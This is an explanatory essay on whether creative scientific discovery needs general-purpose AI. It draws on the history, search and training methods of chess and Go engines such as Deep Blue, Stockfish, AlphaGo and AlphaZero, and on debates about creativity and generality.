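# Does creative scientific reasoning require general-purpose AI? The evidence from chess and Go engines

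## What is the dispute about?

Chess and Go engines are computer programs that choose moves in a board game. The best of them have been stronger than any human for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Some of its moves, especially the one known as "move 37", went against what professionals had learned to play, and many professionals called its style creative. But neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo can do anything except play its game. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine as limited as a Go engine could make original discoveries in a science such as chemistry, or whether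 that takes a system with much wider abilities.

AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero cannot adapt to even small changes in the rules or the board. Halina's *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), a philosophical study of AlphaGo, mentions two variants of Go that differ slightly from the standard game. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners of the board, and the Korean variant bangneki adds a fixed wager for every ten points of the losing margin. Human players can usually adapt to both, but AlphaGo cannot, because DeepMind built and trained it for a 19-by-19 board under standard Chinese rules, with 7.5 points of compensation for the player who moves second. AlphaZero cannot handle a different board size, because its neural network accepts input of only one fixed size (*AlphaViT*, 2024). According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*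 (2016), skilled people can play on boards from 9 by 9 up to 38 by 38, and even on one shaped like the English city of Milton Keynes, without relearning the game from scratch.

Some of this inflexibility is a design choice. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that the Go engine KataGo takes the rule settings as input and was trained partly on games with randomly varied rules, so it should play properly under a range of them. But its developer had to think of those variations beforehand.

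Some people conclude from chess and Go engines that creative reasoning does not require general-purpose AI. If a program that only plays Go can find ideas that people had missed in 3,000 years of play, a program that works only on proteins might find ideas that biologists have missed.

Others reply that a game's pieces, legal moves and winning condition are fixed in advance, while scientists have to work out what their problem is. They argue that this work draws on knowledge from many fields, and that a narrow system has knowledge of only one.

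### Three things people call "general"

A narrow system, such as a Go engine or a program that predicts protein shapes, is a trained system that works in only one domain. A general-purpose system is a single trained system that handles many unrelated kinds of task, including tasks nobody built it for. A system can also fall between the two. The entry on narrow AI on the online forum LessWrong treats generality as a matter of degree. It places large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text) fairly high, because text covers so much, but below humans.

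Much confusion comes from the word "general", because people also apply it to learning algorithms. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It learned by self-play, or playing against copies of itself, with the same settings for all three games except one that controls random exploration. The algorithm is general in this sense, but the researchers trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays chess cannot play Go. As Halina points out, people can retrain the same algorithm on a new game, but what it learned on the old one does not transfer.

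"General" can also describe a system that performs well at many things. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the system and μ is an environment, which can be any task with rewards that a computer could simulate, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward the system can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so every extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the sum. Deep Blue's total is very low because it earns a high V only in chess, which is complex enough to carry little weight. A crude program that records which action has earned the most reward in each situation, and usually repeats it, would score higher. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, since no procedure finds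 K for every environment, but it shows why excelling at one game adds little to a system's breadth.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills quickly. Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol had trained on at least 100 million games. Chollet therefore measures intelligence by how much skill a system gains from a given amount of knowledge and practice, over a given range of tasks. This also explains why chess skill is evidence of a broader ability in people but not in programs that engineers built for chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a broader ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability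 to learn other things.

*The Othello AI Arena* (2025), a test of how fast systems adapt to altered versions of the board game Othello, describes an experienced board-game player who moved from one version to another. The layout was the same, but the capture rule had changed so that pieces could jump over obstacles. The player soon noticed that moves were not having the expected results. When this player suspected a rule change, they would spend the first game trying out moves to see what happened. One person's behavior is weak evidence about people in general, but it illustrates well the ability that Chollet has in mind.

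### Where current systems fall

The table classifies five systems by these three senses of the word. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, uses a language model to write and improve computer programs. An automatic scorer is a reliable procedure that rates a candidate answer using little computation.

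| System | Can people reuse the learning method? | What can one trained system do? | Can it take on a new kind of task without retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2016 version | Hardly; people wrote most of its chess knowledge by hand | Chess | No |
| AlphaZero | Yes, for similar two-player games | One game per trained copy | No |
| AlphaFold | Little; its designers shaped it for proteins | Protein structures | No |
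| AlphaEvolve | It runs on existing language models | Search for better programs in many fields | Yes, where someone can supply an automatic scorer |
| A frontier language model of 2026 | Yes | Text, code, mathematics and much else | Often, from instructions alone |

Stockfish, a chess engine, is at the narrow end of every column. The 2016 version rated a position by adding up features that people had chosen, such as pawn structure and king safety, and used chess-specific rules to skip unpromising moves. Silver and colleagues observe that applying such engines to other problems takes significant human effort. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, describes the history of game programs as progress from narrow intelligence towards "somewhat more general intelligence". This description fits the methods, which came to learn features that people once wrote by hand, but the resulting chess and Go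 programs were about as narrow as earlier ones.

AlphaEvolve is hard to assign to either side of the dispute. The physicist Mario Krenn, in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, calls it general-purpose and contrasts it with AlphaFold, whose learning algorithm people designed for a single task. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses the same term, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes uses ranging from physics to electricity grids. Yet Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), who tried it on 67 mathematical problems, write in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that it is not a general-purpose solver even within mathematics. It works best where a score can guide the search by small improvements, and the user normally has to supply the scorer. Both descriptions are right, because AlphaEvolve combines a broad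 language model with a restricted way of working. Anyone who counts its discoveries as evidence for one side should therefore say which part was responsible for them.

### What counts as creative

The usual definition of creativity comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who in *Creativity in a Nutshell* calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. "New" can mean new to the person who has the idea or new in human history, and a scientific discovery has to be new in the second sense. The definition applies to the idea, regardless of how anyone or anything arrived at it. Boden then distinguishes three ways of arriving at creative ideas.

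Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted way of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Chess is one such space. Its rules are fixed but allow so many moves that most remain untried, whereas players of noughts and crosses ran out of new moves long ago. Transformational creativity changes the space itself. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. As long as chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, nobody could propose a ring. Kekulé dropped that assumption and suggested that benzene is a ring, which opened up a new area of chemistry.

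According to Boden, most of what creative scientists do is exploratory, and even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rare transformations had opened. If so, an argument that rests only on revolutions like Kekulé's doesn't apply to most of science. Boden also thought that combination, which comes easily to people, was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for AI, because useful combinations depend on a rich store of knowledge about the world. That is a reason to expect breadth to matter, although she was writing in 2009, before large language models changed how much knowledge a program can draw on. Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, since any change of rule, however small, permits something that was impossible before.

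### The stages of scientific reasoning

Science is also too broad to treat as a single task. In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) split it into an "easy problem", finding the best answer to a well-specified question, and a "hard problem", coming up with the question. In the hard problem, scientists have to decide which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it should meet before they can search for the theory. A slightly finer division has five stages: choosing a question, forming concepts, generating hypotheses, testing them and judging the result.

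Their account of Antoine Lavoisier and the discovery of oxygen shows all five. Eighteenth-century chemists knew that lead gains weight when heated slowly, which was odd because their theory held that heated metals lose a substance called phlogiston. The question was why the metal gets heavier. To answer it, Lavoisier needed the concept that air can combine chemically with other substances, which most chemists on the European continent did not have. That concept allowed him to hypothesize that part of the air goes into the metal. To test this, he had to measure the air as well as the solids and liquids, which chemists had not routinely done. To judge the result, he had to ask whether the weights before and after now balanced, and whether the same account held for other reactions. Some of the results did not fit, so he revised the concept to include several kinds of air.

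Battleday and Gershman put the most stress on the return to an earlier stage. Scientists often discover halfway through that they are working on the wrong problem. With AlphaFold, people had settled the input, the output and the measure of error before training began, and the program worked on what was left. The rules of Go settle the same things for a Go engine. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with Einstein's E = mc². Anyone with school algebra can solve the equation, but formulating it took a new way of representing mass and energy. Some of the early choices may not have an objective answer. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed* (2025) repeats Battleday and Gershman's point that specifying a problem involves taste and style as well as facts.

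### Two meanings of "necessary"

The claim that creative science needs general-purpose AI could mean that no narrow system could do it, even in principle. One narrow system that clearly did creative science would refute that, however long it took and whatever it cost. The claim could also mean that, in practice, no narrow system will do it sooner or more cheaply than a general-purpose one. Settling this practical claim requires comparing dates, costs and human labour, and the answer may differ between fields.

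Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that human experts using more traditional methods could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements. But they report that preparing a problem for it took a few hours at most on average, and they expect that an equivalent traditional set-up would typically take significantly longer. So a system built on a broad language model saved a lot of work on those results, though it was not necessary in principle.

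Efficiency can also favour narrow systems. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that a system with limited resources gains more by concentrating on a few tasks than by spreading itself over many. They deny that even humans are general. Their argument for specialisation is persuasive once somebody has picked the task, but it leaves out the resources needed to pick it and to build another specialised system for the next one. The answer also depends on whose work we count. If a human scientist chooses the question and writes the scorer, general intelligence has taken part, though not artificial general intelligence.

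Agency, the pursuit of goals through actions in the world, is separate from generality, although people often confuse the two. Deep Blue pursued a goal, though only on a chessboard, and Legg and Hutter use it as their example of "a very specialised agent". A laboratory robot that runs one kind of experiment all night, adjusting each trial based on the last, also has some agency but little generality. A language model that answers one question on any subject and then stops is very general but has hardly any agency.

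## How do chess and Go engines find moves that surprise experts?

Chess and Go engines choose a move by searching, or trying out moves and replies on an internal copy of the board, and by evaluating the positions that result. Either step can produce a move that surprises an expert. The engine may have followed a line of play that the expert dismissed at a glance, or it may rate the final position differently from the way people have learned to. Older chess engines surprised people mainly through search, because people had written the rules they used to evaluate positions. AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions for themselves.

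### Deep Blue and Stockfish

Plaat traces the combination of search and evaluation back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The usual way to combine them is the minimax rule. The program scores the positions at the end of its search and works backwards from them. It selects the move that leads to the highest score on its own turns and the move that leads to the lowest score on the opponent's turns.

IBM built Deep Blue as a special-purpose supercomputer for this kind of search. It evaluated 200 million positions per second, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997.

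The 2016 version of Stockfish, which Silver and colleagues describe in detail, had a very similar design. It gave each of its hand-chosen features a weight when it added them up to score a position s:

$$v(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots$$

Each φ is one feature, such as the balance of material, and each w is its weight, which the developers tuned partly by hand. The sum can be misleading halfway through an exchange of pieces, so Stockfish followed the captures until the position was quiet before calculating it.

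Stockfish also used a method called alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose the engine has found that move A leads to an equal position at worst. If the first reply it considers to move B would capture its queen for nothing, it can reject B without checking the other replies, because B is already worse than A. Stockfish also made riskier cuts based on chess knowledge, and looked further ahead in promising lines, such as those with checks. It had a book of openings and, for endgames, a table of the best move in every position with six pieces or fewer.

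This design can find strong moves that people miss. Plaat explains that minimax programs tried every move because one that looks harmless may start a deep attack, whereas human players save time by ignoring most moves. But the evaluation at the end of each line still came from people. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that Stockfish had trouble with fundamentally different kinds of positions because it relied on human ideas of a good position.

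Stockfish has since moved away from that reliance. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as an alpha-beta engine with an added neural network, NNUE, that helps it evaluate positions. Earlier chess programs with neural evaluators had lost to programs with hand-written evaluators, which were much faster and so allowed a deeper search. NNUE avoids most of that slowdown because it is small and recalculates only what each move changed.

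### How AlphaGo learned to play

The chess design did not work for Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of legal moves at about 35 in a typical chess position and 250 in a typical Go position. A chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150, so Go has roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible lines of play. Go positions are also harder to evaluate. A chess engine can count a queen as worth more than a knight, but Go stones are all alike, and the value of each depends on the stones around it.

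In 2006, researchers introduced a different kind of search, Monte Carlo tree search, which deliberately tries only a sample of the possible moves. To evaluate a position, a program could play many quick, partly random games from it to the end and count how many it won. Plaat, who was used to minimax, recalls that missing moves on purpose seemed strange, "yet it worked in Go". Go programs using this method reached strong amateur level and stayed there for about ten years.

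AlphaGo kept this search and added two neural networks to guide it. A policy network estimates which moves are worth considering, and a value network estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. DeepMind trained the networks in three stages.

In the first stage, the policy network learned to imitate strong human players. It trained on about 30 million positions, each paired with the move the player chose, from 160,000 games on an online Go server. It then predicted the human move in 57% of positions it had not seen before, while the best result from other research groups at the time was 44.4%.

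Imitation can only teach a network to play like the people it copies, so the second stage used self-play. A copy of the policy network played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The resulting network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time.

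The third stage produced the value network. The improved policy played another 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game. When the researchers trained the network on whole games instead, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and have the same winner. Its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

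Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that these methods were all fairly standard and are taught in ordinary courses on reinforcement learning (training by reward). The combination and the scale were new. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In that match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

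### How the search decides what to look at

During a game, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position at the edge. AlphaGo evaluates that position with the value network, plays one quick game from it to the end, and averages the two results. It then uses the average to update its records for every move along the way.

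At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move a that has the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here s is the position and a is a possible move. Q(s,a) is the average result so far of the simulations that included the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(s,a) is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gives it before any search. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and N(s,a) is the number of those that continued with this move. The constant c controls how strongly the program favours exploring. AlphaGo used a value of 5 against Fan Hui.

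The second part of the formula is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that the policy network gives a high probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries them. The bonus grows for a move that the search has not tried, because N(s) rises while N(s,a) stays at zero.

In a hypothetical game, the policy network gives a move a prior of 0.0001, meaning that a strong human would play it once in 10,000 times. With c = 5, if the move is still untried after 10,000 simulations, its bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05, equivalent to an extra 2.5 percentage points of winning chance. If it is still untried after 1,000,000 simulations, the bonus is 0.5, or 25 percentage points.

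Suppose also that the search has so far spent nearly all its time on a favourite move with a prior of 0.5 and an average result of 0.1, and that the program counts an untried move's Q as zero. After 10,000 simulations, the favourite scores about 0.125 in total and the unlikely move scores 0.05, so the search stays with the favourite. The two scores meet after about 50,000 simulations, and the search then tries the unlikely move for the first time, which halves that move's bonus. If the result is poor, the search goes back to the favourite. If it is good, the move's Q goes up and the search tries it again. A long search can therefore reach a move that the policy network rates as one no human would play.

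When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, since a move with only a few tries can have a high average by luck. If these two moves differ, AlphaGo searches for longer.

In AlphaGo, the network trained to imitate human players guided the search better than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the other network to settle on a single best one.

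### Move 37 and move 78

On move 37 of the second game in its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Halina quotes a Go proverb about such choices, "high move for influence, low move for territory", where high means the fourth line and low means the third. A stone on the third line helps to secure points along the edge, while one on the fourth gives up some of those points for strength towards the centre. By playing on the fifth line, AlphaGo invited Lee to take territory along the fourth, which players thought was too much to give away.

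The commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would have played AlphaGo's move. DeepMind's engineers looked into the program and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have. Dean explains that this estimate came from the policy network, which imitated human players. It therefore measures how unusual the move was among people, not how good it was. AlphaGo played the move because its search had found good results despite the low probability.

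Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and later lost the game, but move 37 did not win it alone. Stronger engines built since then rate it as a good move, though not the only good one, and their estimate of each side's chances barely changes when it is played. Its advantage lay in how the stones would work together over the next fifty to a hundred moves, rather than in a capture that a player could have worked out in advance. The value network had learned to make this kind of judgement from self-play. Later networks that learned from self-play rank the move as a natural candidate before any search. This suggests that AlphaGo needed search to find the move mainly because its first suggestions came from human games.

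AlphaGo also had a different goal from many human players: it maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. In Scientific American's example, it would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty. Someone who counts territory may see that choice as a mistake.

In the fourth game, Lee used move 78 to wedge a white stone between two black ones, and AlphaGo began to play badly. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), Silver cancelled the team's plans for the next day so they could look for a bug. They found none, and team member Ioannis Antonoglou attributed the defeat to the ingenuity of Lee's move. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), reports that AlphaGo's calculations had not included the move, and that the program then made elementary errors until it resigned.

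The selection formula probably explains why AlphaGo missed the strength of move 78. AlphaGo uses the same formula for its opponent's replies as for its own moves. If a reply has a very low prior, the search may barely explore it, and the program then detects its strength only after the opponent has played it. The search had enough time to overcome a low prior for move 37, but apparently not for move 78.

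Engines still surprise the best players. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced KataGo in a three-game match with a two-stone head start. After the first game, Shin said the third move had been completely unexpected and had made all his preparation useless. He lost that game but won the series, a first for a human according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

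### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo first learned from human games, so its early move choices reflected human play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and was given only the rules. A single network replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer played quick games to the end to evaluate positions.

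The main change was to use tree search during training. For every move in a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations, which usually pointed to a better move than the network's first suggestion. The training procedure then adjusted the network so that next time its first suggestion would be closer to what the search had found. A better network made the next search better, which gave the network something better still to copy. The procedure did this by minimising an error:

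$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first part compares the network's predicted result, v, with the actual result of the game, z. The second part compares the network's probability for each move, p, with the share of the search's simulations that went to that move, π. A small third term, omitted above, discourages very large weights in the network, and none of the three terms uses human opinions about Go.

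After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million training games, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go and then went beyond some of it. After three hours it chased captures as a beginner would, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and influence. It found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but eventually preferred variations that nobody had known before. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", which are long chains of forced captures, but AlphaGo Zero learned them surprisingly late.

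The researchers also trained an identical network on human games. It played more like an expert, predicting professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi. In nine hours of chess training, it played 44 million games on 5,000 specialised processors, overtaking Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match, with a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been far better at picking out the positions worth searching. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search also helped because it averages over many of the network's evaluations, which tends to cancel out their errors, whereas minimax can carry the largest error through to the final decision.

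In one game against Stockfish, AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and tried to give up a fifth. Stockfish's evaluation, which put a value on each pawn, showed Stockfish winning easily. AlphaZero, which had no fixed value for a pawn, had learned from self-play that the position it was getting was worth more than the four pawns.

### Strong play without search

Researchers can find out how much of this skill comes from looking ahead and how much is already in the network by switching off the search and playing whichever move the network ranks highest. They compare the results using Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time.

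| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015, on one machine | 1,517 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 3,055 | 5,185 |

Search added well over 1,000 rating points in both cases. Yet AlphaGo Zero's network alone was almost as strong as the full version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which searched across many machines and had a rating of 3,144. The network could now do much of what had once required a long search.

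Chess networks can also play well without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained a network to reproduce the judgements of Stockfish 16. Without search, it played at grandmaster level against people online, though it remained weaker than Stockfish itself. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, has networks that are even stronger without search. One reaches grandmaster level using only its policy network, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

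These networks can also recognise features of a position that seem to require long calculation, such as a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break down. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) found the only move that kept a fortress intact and correctly rated the position as a draw. How a network does this is still not fully clear. The robotics researcher Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had always found it mysterious that a ten-layer network could stand in for such a deep search. "Without search" means that the program around the network does not search, but the network itself may still look ahead, and some researchers have looked for signs of this.

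A trained network can beat most people without searching, but these networks all learned from examples that search produced. Leela's network learned from games in which a tree search chose the moves, and the Stockfish imitator learned from Stockfish, which searches.

### What the designers supplied

Even AlphaZero did not start from nothing. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that they built in, and most of it falls under four headings:

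- The exact rules, including special cases such as castling and draws by repetition. The layout of the network's input also matched the grid of the board.
- A perfect simulator. AlphaZero could work out exactly what position any sequence of moves would lead to, without playing it against a real opponent.
- A fixed set of moves. In chess, the network gives a probability to each of 4,672 possible moves, and the program removes the illegal ones.
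- A final score. The rules determine whether a finished game is a win, a draw or a loss, so every game ends with a correct answer to learn from.

The simulator and the final score made it possible to learn from so many games. Forty-four million games in nine hours is about 1,400 games per second, and nobody had to check the results.

DeepMind's later program, MuZero (2020), learned to plan without being given the rules, as Dean notes, and could play both board games and Atari video games. But it still learned by playing games that people had chosen, with the available moves and the scoring already set.

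## Are these engines creative?

By Boden's definition, move 37 was a creative idea because it was new, surprised the experts and was good. Meeting that definition doesn't show whether AlphaGo solves problems in anything like the way people and animals do. Halina addresses this question using the standards of comparative psychology, the study of how different species think. Researchers in that field compare animals with very different brains and bodies, so their standards don't depend on the thinker being human.

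### Two tests from animal psychology

Psychologists call a solution insightful if it arrives complete, without trial and error. In one experiment, a raven finds food hanging from its perch on a string too long to pull up in one go. Some ravens solve this on their first attempt by pulling up a length of string, holding it underfoot and repeating until they can reach the food. Halina identifies two abilities that researchers often treat as critical to this kind of success.

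One is the ability to simulate a course of action before carrying it out, as the raven may do with the string. Halina thinks AlphaGo can do this because its tree search tries out moves on an internal board before the program chooses one. She compares AlphaGo with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "Popperian creatures", animals that test hypotheses in their heads before acting on them.

The second test is domain-general understanding, or knowledge of properties such as weight and rigidity that applies in many situations. In a classic experiment, people receive a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to attach the lit candle to a wall. Few think of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf, because they see it only as a container, a habit psychologists call functional fixedness. Someone who thinks of the box as a rigid object can get past this habit. AlphaGo has no domain-general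 knowledge, so it fails the test. Its policy network receives only 48 grids of 19 by 19 points, which record such things as the colour of each stone and the empty points next to it.

Halina also gives an example of how easily observers can overrate a clever performance. In 2002 a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. She seemed to understand what hooks do. But she sometimes made a hook and then tried to use the other end, and biologists later found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools as part of their normal behaviour.

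The second test defines insight as requiring breadth, so any program that only plays Go will fail it. This failure shows that AlphaGo works differently from a raven, but not that breadth is necessary for creative results. Halina concludes that AlphaGo reaches new, surprising and valuable moves by a process unlike the one found in animals, and she does not claim that such results require breadth.

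### Did AlphaGo transform Go?

Halina also credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, the kind that changes a conceptual space. Boden defines such a space as "any disciplined way of thinking" that a social group knows and values, and professional Go theory fits that description. Professionals study joseki, corner sequences they consider fair to both sides, but AlphaGo regularly breaks off a joseki early to play elsewhere, with good results. According to a proverb, "the second line is the route to defeat", yet players now credit AlphaGo with a new joseki, the "giant crawl", which consists of playing repeatedly along the second line. Halina suggests that proverbs and joseki helped people learn the game but also caused functional fixedness. After years of avoiding the second line, players found it hard to see other uses for it.

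Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, reach the opposite conclusion. They accept that move 37 was an authentic discovery by AlphaGo, but they count it as exploratory creativity because AlphaGo and AlphaZero find new possibilities inside a space they cannot extend. They define that space by the rules of the game, whereas Halina defines it by the beliefs of Go players.

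Kekulé's benzene ring helps to decide between them. Kekulé gave up an assumption that he had shared with other chemists. AlphaGo had no such assumption, only low probabilities for unusual moves, which a long search could override. Halina could answer that by this standard Kekulé was only exploring too, since rings were chemically possible all along, just as moves on the second line were always legal. But Kekulé needed a new idea of what a molecule could be before he could consider a ring, whereas every point on the second line was already among AlphaGo's options. It seems that AlphaGo explored a fixed space, and that the people who studied its games then transformed their own ideas about Go. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, sets an even higher standard, asking for an AI that could invent a game as good as Go.

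### How human play changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the change in human play in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. To rate each move, they had KataGo simulate 10,000 game patterns, and compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. They counted a game as more novel the earlier it reached a sequence of moves that nobody in the database had played before.

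The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and superhuman engines became available in 2017. Novelty rose sharply at the same time, after a long decline as the growing record of games left fewer openings untried. Before the engines, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which closed most of the gap.

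Players seem to have learned something more general than a list of the engines' moves. They do copy the engines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) notes that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since 2017, when such a program became public. But Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99% of games have left every recorded sequence, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the engine's line. However, the index measures quality by KataGo's judgement, so it would miss any good human idea that KataGo undervalues.

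A natural experiment strengthens the case that engines caused the improvement. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new engines and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. It is less certain how radical the change was. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) points out that some recent shifts in opening moves look less "alien" in light of the game's history.

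### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Shin and colleagues studied the effects of engines on people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside the engine for ideas that people did not yet have. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from the same search. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that separated the good line from the bad ones:

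$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here z⁺ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ is its activity at the same step of a worse line. Minimising the first expression keeps most entries of v at zero, so v captures little besides the difference between the two activities. Schut and colleagues call each such direction a concept.

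The researchers kept a candidate concept only if it could be taught to another program. To test this, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped any concept that could be rebuilt from patterns in grandmasters' games at least as well as from patterns in AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

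Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. One went from 0 to 5 correct out of 12, another from 4 to 7 and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

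In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. Chess players knew each part of the plan but not the combination, and the grandmaster who studied this concept called one of its ideas "not natural".

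The experiment had four players and no control group, so it is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves, although players at that level already look for them.

### Positions that AlphaZero misjudges

AlphaZero also misjudges some positions in its own game. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah et al., 2023) collects chess positions that confuse engines, although people can solve most of them. Some are named after the physicist Roger Penrose. In the original Penrose position, White can draw by moving the king from one white square to another, and every other move loses. AlphaZero's network rated the position as a win for White, and its search then changed the rating to a loss.

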